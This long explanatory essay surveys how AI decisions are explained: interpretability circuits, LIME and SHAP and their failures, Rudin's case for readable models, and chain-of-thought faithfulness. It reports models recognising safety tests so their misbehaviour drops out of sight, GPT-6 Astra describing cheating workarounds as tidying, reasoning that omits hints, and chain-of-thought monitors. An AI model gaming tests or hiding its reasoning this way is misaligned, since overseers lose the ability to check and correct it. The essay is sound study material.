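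cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The formula gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching formula for the sine narrows the angle to 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network did the equivalent on several circles at once. When the researchers removed the parts of its activations that had no role in this method, its predictions did not get worse.

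Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the explanation did not hold for every network that had learned the task. Some networks used the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. This point lies towards 7 o'clock for 9 and 5 and for 8 and 6, but in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock, for 11 and 3. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have their halfway points on the same straight line through the centre, so a network can get the answer from the line without multiplying cosines.

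The two methods give the same answers, but the halfway-point method works less well when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the clock, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to detect. A network that uses halfway points should therefore give less confident answers for such pairs, unlike one that uses the trigonometric formula. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart, and found that some networks combined them. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues revised the account again, arguing that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

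In this case, more research improved the explanation, and a test could distinguish the two methods. The same year, Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported a problem that was harder to resolve in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and check which ones met the field's usual standards. Many did, and they were incompatible with one another. Several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started with algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places.

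Several circuits can pass the test when a network contains a backup, such as two neurons that carry the same signal. Either neuron alone can reproduce the behaviour, so two researchers may each find a different one and conclude that the other neuron is unnecessary.

A neuron can have more than one interpretation because its activations have no built-in meaning. For example, two descriptions fit every case for a neuron that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 means "true" for both the inputs and the output, the neuron computes "and". It computes "or" if 1 means "false", because the output is then false only when both inputs are.

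Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and allows people to control it, even if other explanations do so equally well. This is reasonable for the "and" and "or" descriptions, which make the same predictions about everything the neuron does, but less reasonable for the two circuits. An engineer who disables one neuron to remove a fault will fail if the other carries the same signal. Someone who wants to know why an output occurred also needs to know that either neuron could have produced it, which neither circuit shows on its own.

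Rival explanations are a problem in language models too. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams trying to map the concepts inside the same model reported different results. Researchers cannot list every candidate explanation for a language model, as Méloux and colleagues did in their study, so they may not know that an equally good rival exists.

### Why laboratories changed their aims

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain everything inside a network. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It would work on practical safety problems and judge its methods by whether they solved those problems.

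The team thought the strongest argument for the change was that the new approach seemed to have more practical impact. More capable models had also made it possible to study new questions experimentally. The team was also disappointed with what the ambitious approach had achieved, both at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, are trained to break activations down into readable features. It had expected classifiers built from these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The features also left a substantial part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that the gap would close. Other obstacles were self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for whatever researchers switch off, and the growing complexity of what models do. A method that traces one token is hard to apply to an agent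 that writes thousands of them and uses tools.

The team's main example of the alternative was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found out why the model was passing, although their understanding of how it recognised a test was very incomplete.

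Google DeepMind still calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, but thinks researchers should judge it by its results on practical tasks. Some of the tasks it suggests would also be good tests of whether someone has found the reason for an output, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively. A complete causal trace isn't necessary for making that prediction and might not be sufficient.

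Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic studies of how models process information.

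The first reasons Lindsey gives have more to do with urgency than disappointment. Developers have relied heavily on what models write to find out what the models are doing, and this may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to use activations to detect misbehaviour as it happens.

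The other pressure comes from incidents such as the break-ins by Anthropic's own models. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs to find the root causes of such behaviour and explain them clearly to the public. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of its situation led to the decision. They can make progress on both questions by combining partial readings of the activations with reruns, even before anyone can trace the whole computation.

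## Explanations fitted to a model after the fact

Few organisations that use machine learning can study a model's activations. A bank that has to explain a refusal is more likely to use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has run. Hatherley and colleagues describe the procedure as approximating the model's reasoning from a record of the model's inputs and outputs.

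Reconstructing why an output occurred requires evidence about the process that produced it, which most post-hoc methods do not use. They run inputs through the model and record the outputs, so an auditor can use them on a model whose weights are secret. Some methods, such as saliency maps that highlight parts of an image, also use gradients from inside the network, but they still relate the input to the output without describing the steps in between.

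Better methods of this kind cannot fully close the gap, because no method can use inputs and outputs alone to distinguish two networks whose outputs always match, such as the one with h1 and h2 and the one with k.

People may also find a post-hoc explanation convincing when it is wrong. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how reasonable it seems to a reader, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches the model's process. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can suggest principled reasoning while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern. A loan officer who expects missed payments to matter will probably accept an explanation that cites them, even if the model relied on the applicant's postcode.

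### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The software makes thousands of altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the model on each copy, then looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that gives nearly the same outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

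In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and π measures how close each copy is to the original. L is the gap between the outputs of f and g, with close copies counting for more, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that there may be no faithful simple formula if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. The choice of features can also rule out the right answer. For example, if the features are patches of a photograph, they can't explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", because no single patch is responsible.

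Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline, usually its average output. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. The score of input i is its Shapley value:

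φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S stands for each possible set of inputs other than i, |S| for the number of inputs in that set, and n for the total number of inputs. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Large models have too many sets to try, so the software usually estimates the sum.

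Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- The scores and the baseline add up to the model's output.
- A missing input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee also found a way to weight the altered copies of an input that LIME uses so that LIME produces Shapley values. Their proof is a good argument for dividing credit among the inputs this way, but an applicant may have a different question.

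A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. Software usually generates them by searching for a small change that reverses the decision. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by entering the changed application.

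### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose a bank records two facts about each applicant. The first input is 1 if the applicant's income is low, and the second is 1 if the applicant has missed payments. An output of 1 means a refusal. The bank could be using either of these rules:

- Both must be 1: it refuses only applicants who have both problems.
- Either may be 1: it refuses anyone who has at least one of them.

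An applicant with both problems, whose inputs are (1,1), gets a refusal under either rule. The baseline is an applicant with neither problem, (0,0), whom both rules accept. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of low income is the average of two effects:

| Rule | Effect of low income if added first | Effect if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
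| Either may be 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Missed payments also get 0.5 under each rule, because the two inputs are interchangeable. The bank would therefore tell the applicant under either rule that half the refusal was due to low income and half to missed payments. But if the applicant clears the missed payments and applies again, the bank would accept the application under the first rule and refuse it again under the second.

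The scores are the same because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, a Shapley value divides any joint effect equally among the inputs involved. Under the first rule, neither input has an effect alone, but together they have an effect of 1, so each gets 0.5. Under the second rule, each input has an effect of 1 alone, but their total effect is also 1, so the joint effect is −1 and each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

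LIME's scores depend on its settings. If it weights all four possible applicants equally, it also gives both inputs 0.5 under both rules. If it gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither problem, who is least like the refused applicant, both scores rise to about 1 under the first rule and fall to about 0 under the second. These scores distinguish the rules, but an applicant who saw two zeros might conclude that neither problem had mattered.

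A counterfactual explanation handles this case better. Under the first rule, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that fixing either problem would be enough, and under the second, that both need fixing. This is a reason for the refusal that the bank can find without looking inside the model. It is still incomplete, because under the first rule a higher income or a clean payment record alone would have reversed the decision, and the bank can choose which to mention.

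Shapley values can be more misleading when there are more inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that for any number of inputs from four up, there are yes-or-no rules for which an input irrelevant to a decision gets a nonzero score and a relevant one gets zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a simpler example, the formula x1 + 2 × x2 × x3. If all three inputs are 1 and the average of each is 0, each input gets a score of 1, but setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting x1 to 0 lowers it by only 1.

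### Tests of whether the scores match the model

These examples show that post-hoc scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Early results for LIME were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained some simple models that used at most ten features for any decision, so that they knew which features LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them.

The researchers also deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the model learned to identify wolves by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

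The experiment did not include a model that ignored the snow, so it could not show whether the explanations would have highlighted snow anyway. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran that kind of comparison with several other methods. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, which made the watermark a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third, on none.

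Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on similar photographs, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. An engineer would want an explanation to reveal this shortcut.

The five methods tested, including a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance regardless of which photographs the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45–67% of the variation in this importance, while whether watermarks had been a clue during training accounted for only 2–3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

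High importance can be correct here, because a network may have to detect a watermark to discount it. But an engineer who saw the watermark highlighted could not tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues think researchers should re-examine earlier successes, since the telling feature in those pictures may also have been the most conspicuous one. They did not test LIME, so their results do not overturn the husky experiment.

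The same explanation method can be fairly faithful on one dataset and poor on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models that were about equally accurate on the same data. On house prices, the correlation between the explanations' ranking of the inputs and a measure of the inputs' real influence was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random scores would give about 0. On wine quality, it was only about 0.3 for both.

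In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reported a test on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers compared SHAP's scores with what happened when they changed the features. The scores correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with the size of a feature's effect. Their correlation with its direction, meaning whether the feature pushed the output up or down, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

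### When the methods disagree

Users of these methods often cannot tell that a score is wrong, but they notice when two methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

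Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely about a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the 11 highest-ranked words were in the same position on both methods' lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

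Two methods can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. In the two-rule example, LIME's scores change with how heavily it weights distant cases, and each set of scores correctly describes a different neighbourhood. But users seldom know which neighbourhood suits their question. When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they settled such conflicts, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

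### Hiding a biased rule

A company that wants a favourable explanation can exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. Many of the altered copies they create do not look like real cases. For instance, a copy might combine one person's age with a criminal record that hardly anyone of that age has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detected such copies and treated them differently:

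- If the input looks real, apply the biased rule.
- If the input looks artificial, apply a harmless rule.

In one test, the researchers used records of 6,172 defendants from Florida and a biased rule that classed people as high-risk purely because they were African-American. LIME's explanations ranked a meaningless feature as most important for every defendant in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool, but in most cases its explanations no longer ranked race first. The decisions about real people remained as biased as before when the researchers targeted LIME, and nearly as biased when they targeted SHAP.

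Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which is meant to make LIME and SHAP more resistant to this kind of manipulation. In August 2026, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* still described both methods as popular but fragile.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Feature-attribution scores can be uninformative even when an honest company calculates them perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, any scoring method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if the scores for two models added together are the sum of the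 scores for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

For example, suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and is 0 at the baseline income and 3 at the applicant's. A complete method has to attribute all 3 points to income. But at the applicant's income, the score might still be rising, or it might have peaked at a slightly lower income and started to fall. A small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the method would attribute 3 points to income in both.

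The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. SHAP's correlation of 0.63 on house prices is much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, the bank can enter a higher income to learn whether a pay rise would help.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, since nobody should expect a simple sum to describe a very complicated model. It proves a more troubling result, that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the two-rule example, low income and missed payments would get a joint score of 1. That avoids splitting the score between them in a misleading way, but the applicant still would not know whether fixing one problem was enough.

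### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should instead use models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or sums with a few terms. The best-known step in the argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of people is wrong for one in ten, without anyone knowing which people those are.

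Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its calculation. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race. It would then explain a prediction by the defendant's race, which the first model never used. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it concluded that COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess defendants, depended on race. A post-hoc explanation can therefore make a fair rule look biased, as well as make a biased rule look fair.

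Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong works against surrogates, the simple models that stand in for a complicated one, because they make a prediction for every case. It is too strong as a claim about every kind of explanation, since an explanation can leave things out without being false. A counterfactual explanation describes only one fact about the model, but that fact may be exactly true.

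Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those, a form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

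In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin concludes from this that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. The argument is still strong for a bank that decides on loans from a table of incomes and missed payments. Such a bank can avoid the whole problem by using a readable model, and it should have to show what it gains from a black box.

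The argument is much weaker for large language models (LLMs), because no short list of rules can read an applicant's letter and reply to it. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", despite sharing Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc methods.

Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from a claim for a state benefit, such as the claimant's income and employment status, and a separate Bayesian network to work out whether the person is eligible. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. Experts would write this one in advance, and a claimant could object to a particular link in it. If the extracted facts contradicted one another, the network would prompt the language model to check them again.

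This is only a design, and Leonelli calls converting ordinary language into the network's fixed categories its most uncertain part. That step would also remain opaque, so if the language model recorded a self-employed claimant as unemployed, everyone could see how the error affected the decision but not why the model made it.

In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to understand by training them with most of their weights fixed at zero. This left few enough connections for researchers to follow some simple behaviours, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and much of what they did remained unexplained. Rudin's alternative is therefore available today for many decisions based on tables of data, but not for a capable chatbot.

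### Where approximate explanations help

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine, where doctors already use models that nobody can interpret. They accept that the explanations only approximate what a model does, but deny that this makes them useless. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis often does not match the mental process that led to it, but patients and colleagues rely on the explanation anyway. Scientists also learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false.

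Defenders of these explanations also cite results. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists using AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced it. Those who saw the explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study they cite, explanations helped people predict more accurately how a model's output would change when its input changed.

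Critics can point to contrary studies, in which explanations made people more inclined to accept whatever the computer suggested, or made the person and the AI less accurate together than they were without explanations. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations also encourage overconfidence, and that designers can reduce the risk, for example by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. They do not regard post-hoc explanation as a complete solution, because they think the black box problem is several problems and no single method will solve them all.

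The defence succeeds when the explanations are meant to help someone make better decisions. A hospital can compare doctors' accuracy with and without the explanations, and if the explanations help, it does not need to know how closely they match the model. Because the results vary so much, the hospital needs to run the comparison with its own doctors and system.

Post-hoc explanations are also useful for finding faults. The students who saw snow highlighted in the husky pictures had a good hypothesis, and engineers could have tested it by changing the background and rerunning the model. The method's faithfulness matters less when someone will check the results.

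The defence is weaker when people have to act on an explanation or challenge it. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but an employee who finds the money will still be turned down. An applicant who pays off a debt because of an inaccurate explanation is in the same position. The bank can prevent this by running the changed application through the model before it sends the letter. Leonelli notes that a person who appeals by disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation, and could win the argument without showing that the model was wrong.

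A reassuring explanation is also poor evidence that a model is fair, especially when the company that supplies the model has something to hide. An auditor would do better to start with the model's decisions about real people. Slack and colleagues built models that appeared unbiased only on inputs that looked artificial, so comparing the models' real decisions by race would have exposed the bias.

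## What a model says about its own reasons

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications can ask the model why it recommended a refusal, which is impossible with most other systems. The model will nearly always give a fluent answer. Whether the answer is good evidence depends partly on when the model wrote it.

A model generates its chain of thought before its recommendation and processes that text when generating the rest, so the words "three missed payments" in the chain of thought can help cause the word "refuse" at the end. An explanation that the bank requests afterwards cannot have caused the refusal. The model generates that explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation, which now includes the refusal.

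A model's account of why it refused could still be accurate, because attention lets the model draw on some of the numbers it computed while writing the refusal. But ordinary training does not check whether the model's explanations match those numbers.

### Carrying the one

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports a clear mismatch between how a model reached an answer and the explanation it gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and then add the tens.

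The researchers had also traced the calculation inside the network, and it worked differently. One path estimated the total while another computed its last digit. Suppose the first path puts the total between 88 and 97. The numbers being added end in 6 and 9, so the second path gives a last digit of 5, and the total must be 95.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many sums with their answers, and training strengthened whatever internal method predicted those answers well. The text also contains many explanations of addition, nearly all written by people describing how people add. Training rewarded the model for predicting those as well, and the usual continuation is "carry the one". The model's explanation therefore describes the method people use rather than the one the network uses.

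The model's account would help a child learn addition, since the school method it describes is sound. It would be less useful to an engineer looking for the source of a mistake. Forgetting to carry the one gives 85, whereas a fault in the path that estimates rough size could also produce 105.

If a model writes out a long sum column by column before it answers, the carried digits appear in the text, and later steps can use them. Unlike an explanation given after the answer, this working may be part of the calculation, but researchers have to test whether it is.

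### Planting a hint

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, the answer did not depend on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no model has a single level of faithfulness.

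Interference shows whether the written steps mattered, but not whether the model left something out. For that, researchers plant a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor I know thinks it's C".
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its working gives the hint as a reason.

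Suppose researchers add a hint to each of 1,000 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. Its working includes the hint as a reason in 60 of those cases, so the apparent rate of faithfulness is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%. But a model that samples its output sometimes changes its answer anyway. If repeating the questions without a hint produces 20 such switches, the hint probably caused only about 180 of the 200, and the rate rises to about 33%. The other two thirds of the explanations leave out something that affected the answer, however sensible they sound.

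Miles Turpin and colleagues used a similar design in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models picked up the pattern, then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on other grounds.

Those models were not trained with the reinforcement learning that teaches newer "reasoning models" to write out their working at length before they answer. James Chua and Owain Evans tested three reasoning models in 2025: QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Lie to Me*, these models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without such training. The experiment used a single set of exam-style questions and only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. A model that admits to following a user's opinion might still not mention that it used a leaked answer key.

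Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. If it supports each "yes" with a different style of argument, at least one argument was probably fitted to an answer the model was already likely to give. Models that write out long reasoning were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

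All these tests compare outputs. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued in 2024 that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. Failing a test is strong evidence that an explanation left something out. Passing is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because the test covers only the influence that the researchers thought to check.

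### What newer models leave out

Companies that monitor their models' written reasoning want to know whether a reader could tell from it what the model was doing. Researchers call this property monitorability. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can be accurate in what it states and still omit what the reader needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, one model did a task and a second tried to answer a question about what the first had done. Some tests used planted hints. In others, the second model had to say which steps the first had taken to solve a problem, or whether the first had cheated on a programming task.

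OpenAI scored the second model, the monitor, with a measure that combines two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of working. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. Astra's brevity is a fairly innocent explanation, since a short chain of thought contains less evidence than a long one.

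On one set of health questions, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its working appeared unrelated to the change. This happened even when the working was long, so length does not fully explain the mismatch. In programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described getting round a restriction. OpenAI says Astra's wording is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

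Oddly, Astra's final answers to the same health questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. Investigators therefore can't assume that a model's private reasoning always discloses more than its final answer.

OpenAI also tested how well models could control their chain of thought when asked. Each question came with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. This control has increased rapidly since earlier OpenAI research, which found that reasoning models struggled to control their chain of thought even when they knew someone was monitoring it.

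In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra answered correctly, but its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, so nobody could have learned from it where the answer came from. This was not deception, because Astra was following instructions.

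A model needs no written steps to recall a name, but when Astra had to do a physics calculation in alternating capital and small letters, the calculation was still readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company has seen no evidence of models concealing reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore misbehave less often while leaving investigators less evidence when it does.

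The reassurance about difficult tasks depends on models still having to write out their working to complete them, and Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 already needs to do this less than Anthropic's earlier models did. The same is probably true of the publicly available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

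Measuring this ability is becoming difficult. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to find the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. Too few long tasks were available, so the paper adds imaginary sets of problems lasting between 2 and 96 hours and assumes that Astra fails them all.

Readings of a model's activations can show some of what it doesn't write. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests without mentioning this in its working. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to affect something the model chose to do in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect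 of evaluation awareness*, finds Anthropic's wording confusing and notes that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% also includes transcripts where the model wrote that it was in a test, so it doesn't measure how often the model left this out of its working.

### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain themselves badly because training never checked their explanations, developers could try checking them during training. To do so, developers need cases where they already know the right explanation.

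In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options, such as flats or loans, according to randomly generated preferences. One set might weight natural light twice as heavily as quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but never stated the preferences. When asked how much weight they gave each attribute, the models answered fairly accurately. Further training on correct answers made them more accurate, including about choices that this training had not covered.

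The models could not have copied these answers from human explanations, because the preferences were random. Researchers can also check the answers without looking inside the network. If a model's answer gives light twice the weight of quiet, a researcher can offer it many pairs of flats and calculate the weights from its choices. This establishes a reason for the choices, but not the internal steps that produced them.

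In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own internal workings, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. The questions covered what a feature represented, how replacing part of the activations would change the output, and which words of a prompt had influenced the output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the models had some access to their own workings and were not just guessing from general knowledge.

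This approach depends on having a correct answer key. If an interpretability method mislabels a feature, the model learns to repeat the mistake. Most real incidents have no answer key, so developers have to hope that accurate reporting carries over from the cases they could check.

OpenAI is also considering what it calls confessions, which a model writes after its answer to report whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards honesty in the confession separately from success at the task, so that admitting to a shortcut does not lower the model's reward. Developers can grade confessions about a shortcut they planted because they know it is there. Confessions about shortcuts they did not plant are harder to grade, since a false denial may look exactly like a true one.

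### Do people do any better?

People are often wrong about their own reasons as well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of experiments on the subject. In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

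Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often infer their reasons from a shared theory of what usually causes such behaviour, rather than observing them, and are right when the theory is right. Claude's account of addition fits this description well, since it was the usual theory of how someone adds two numbers.

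Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that it makes little sense to hold machines to a radically different standard of explanation from people. When a machine takes over a job from a human official, the rules for explaining decisions should at first be the same. Human brains are also too complicated to follow step by step, and nobody expects officials to explain their decisions that way. If a council banned tall buildings, the public would learn far more from hearing that its members wanted to protect local parks than from scans of their brains as they voted.

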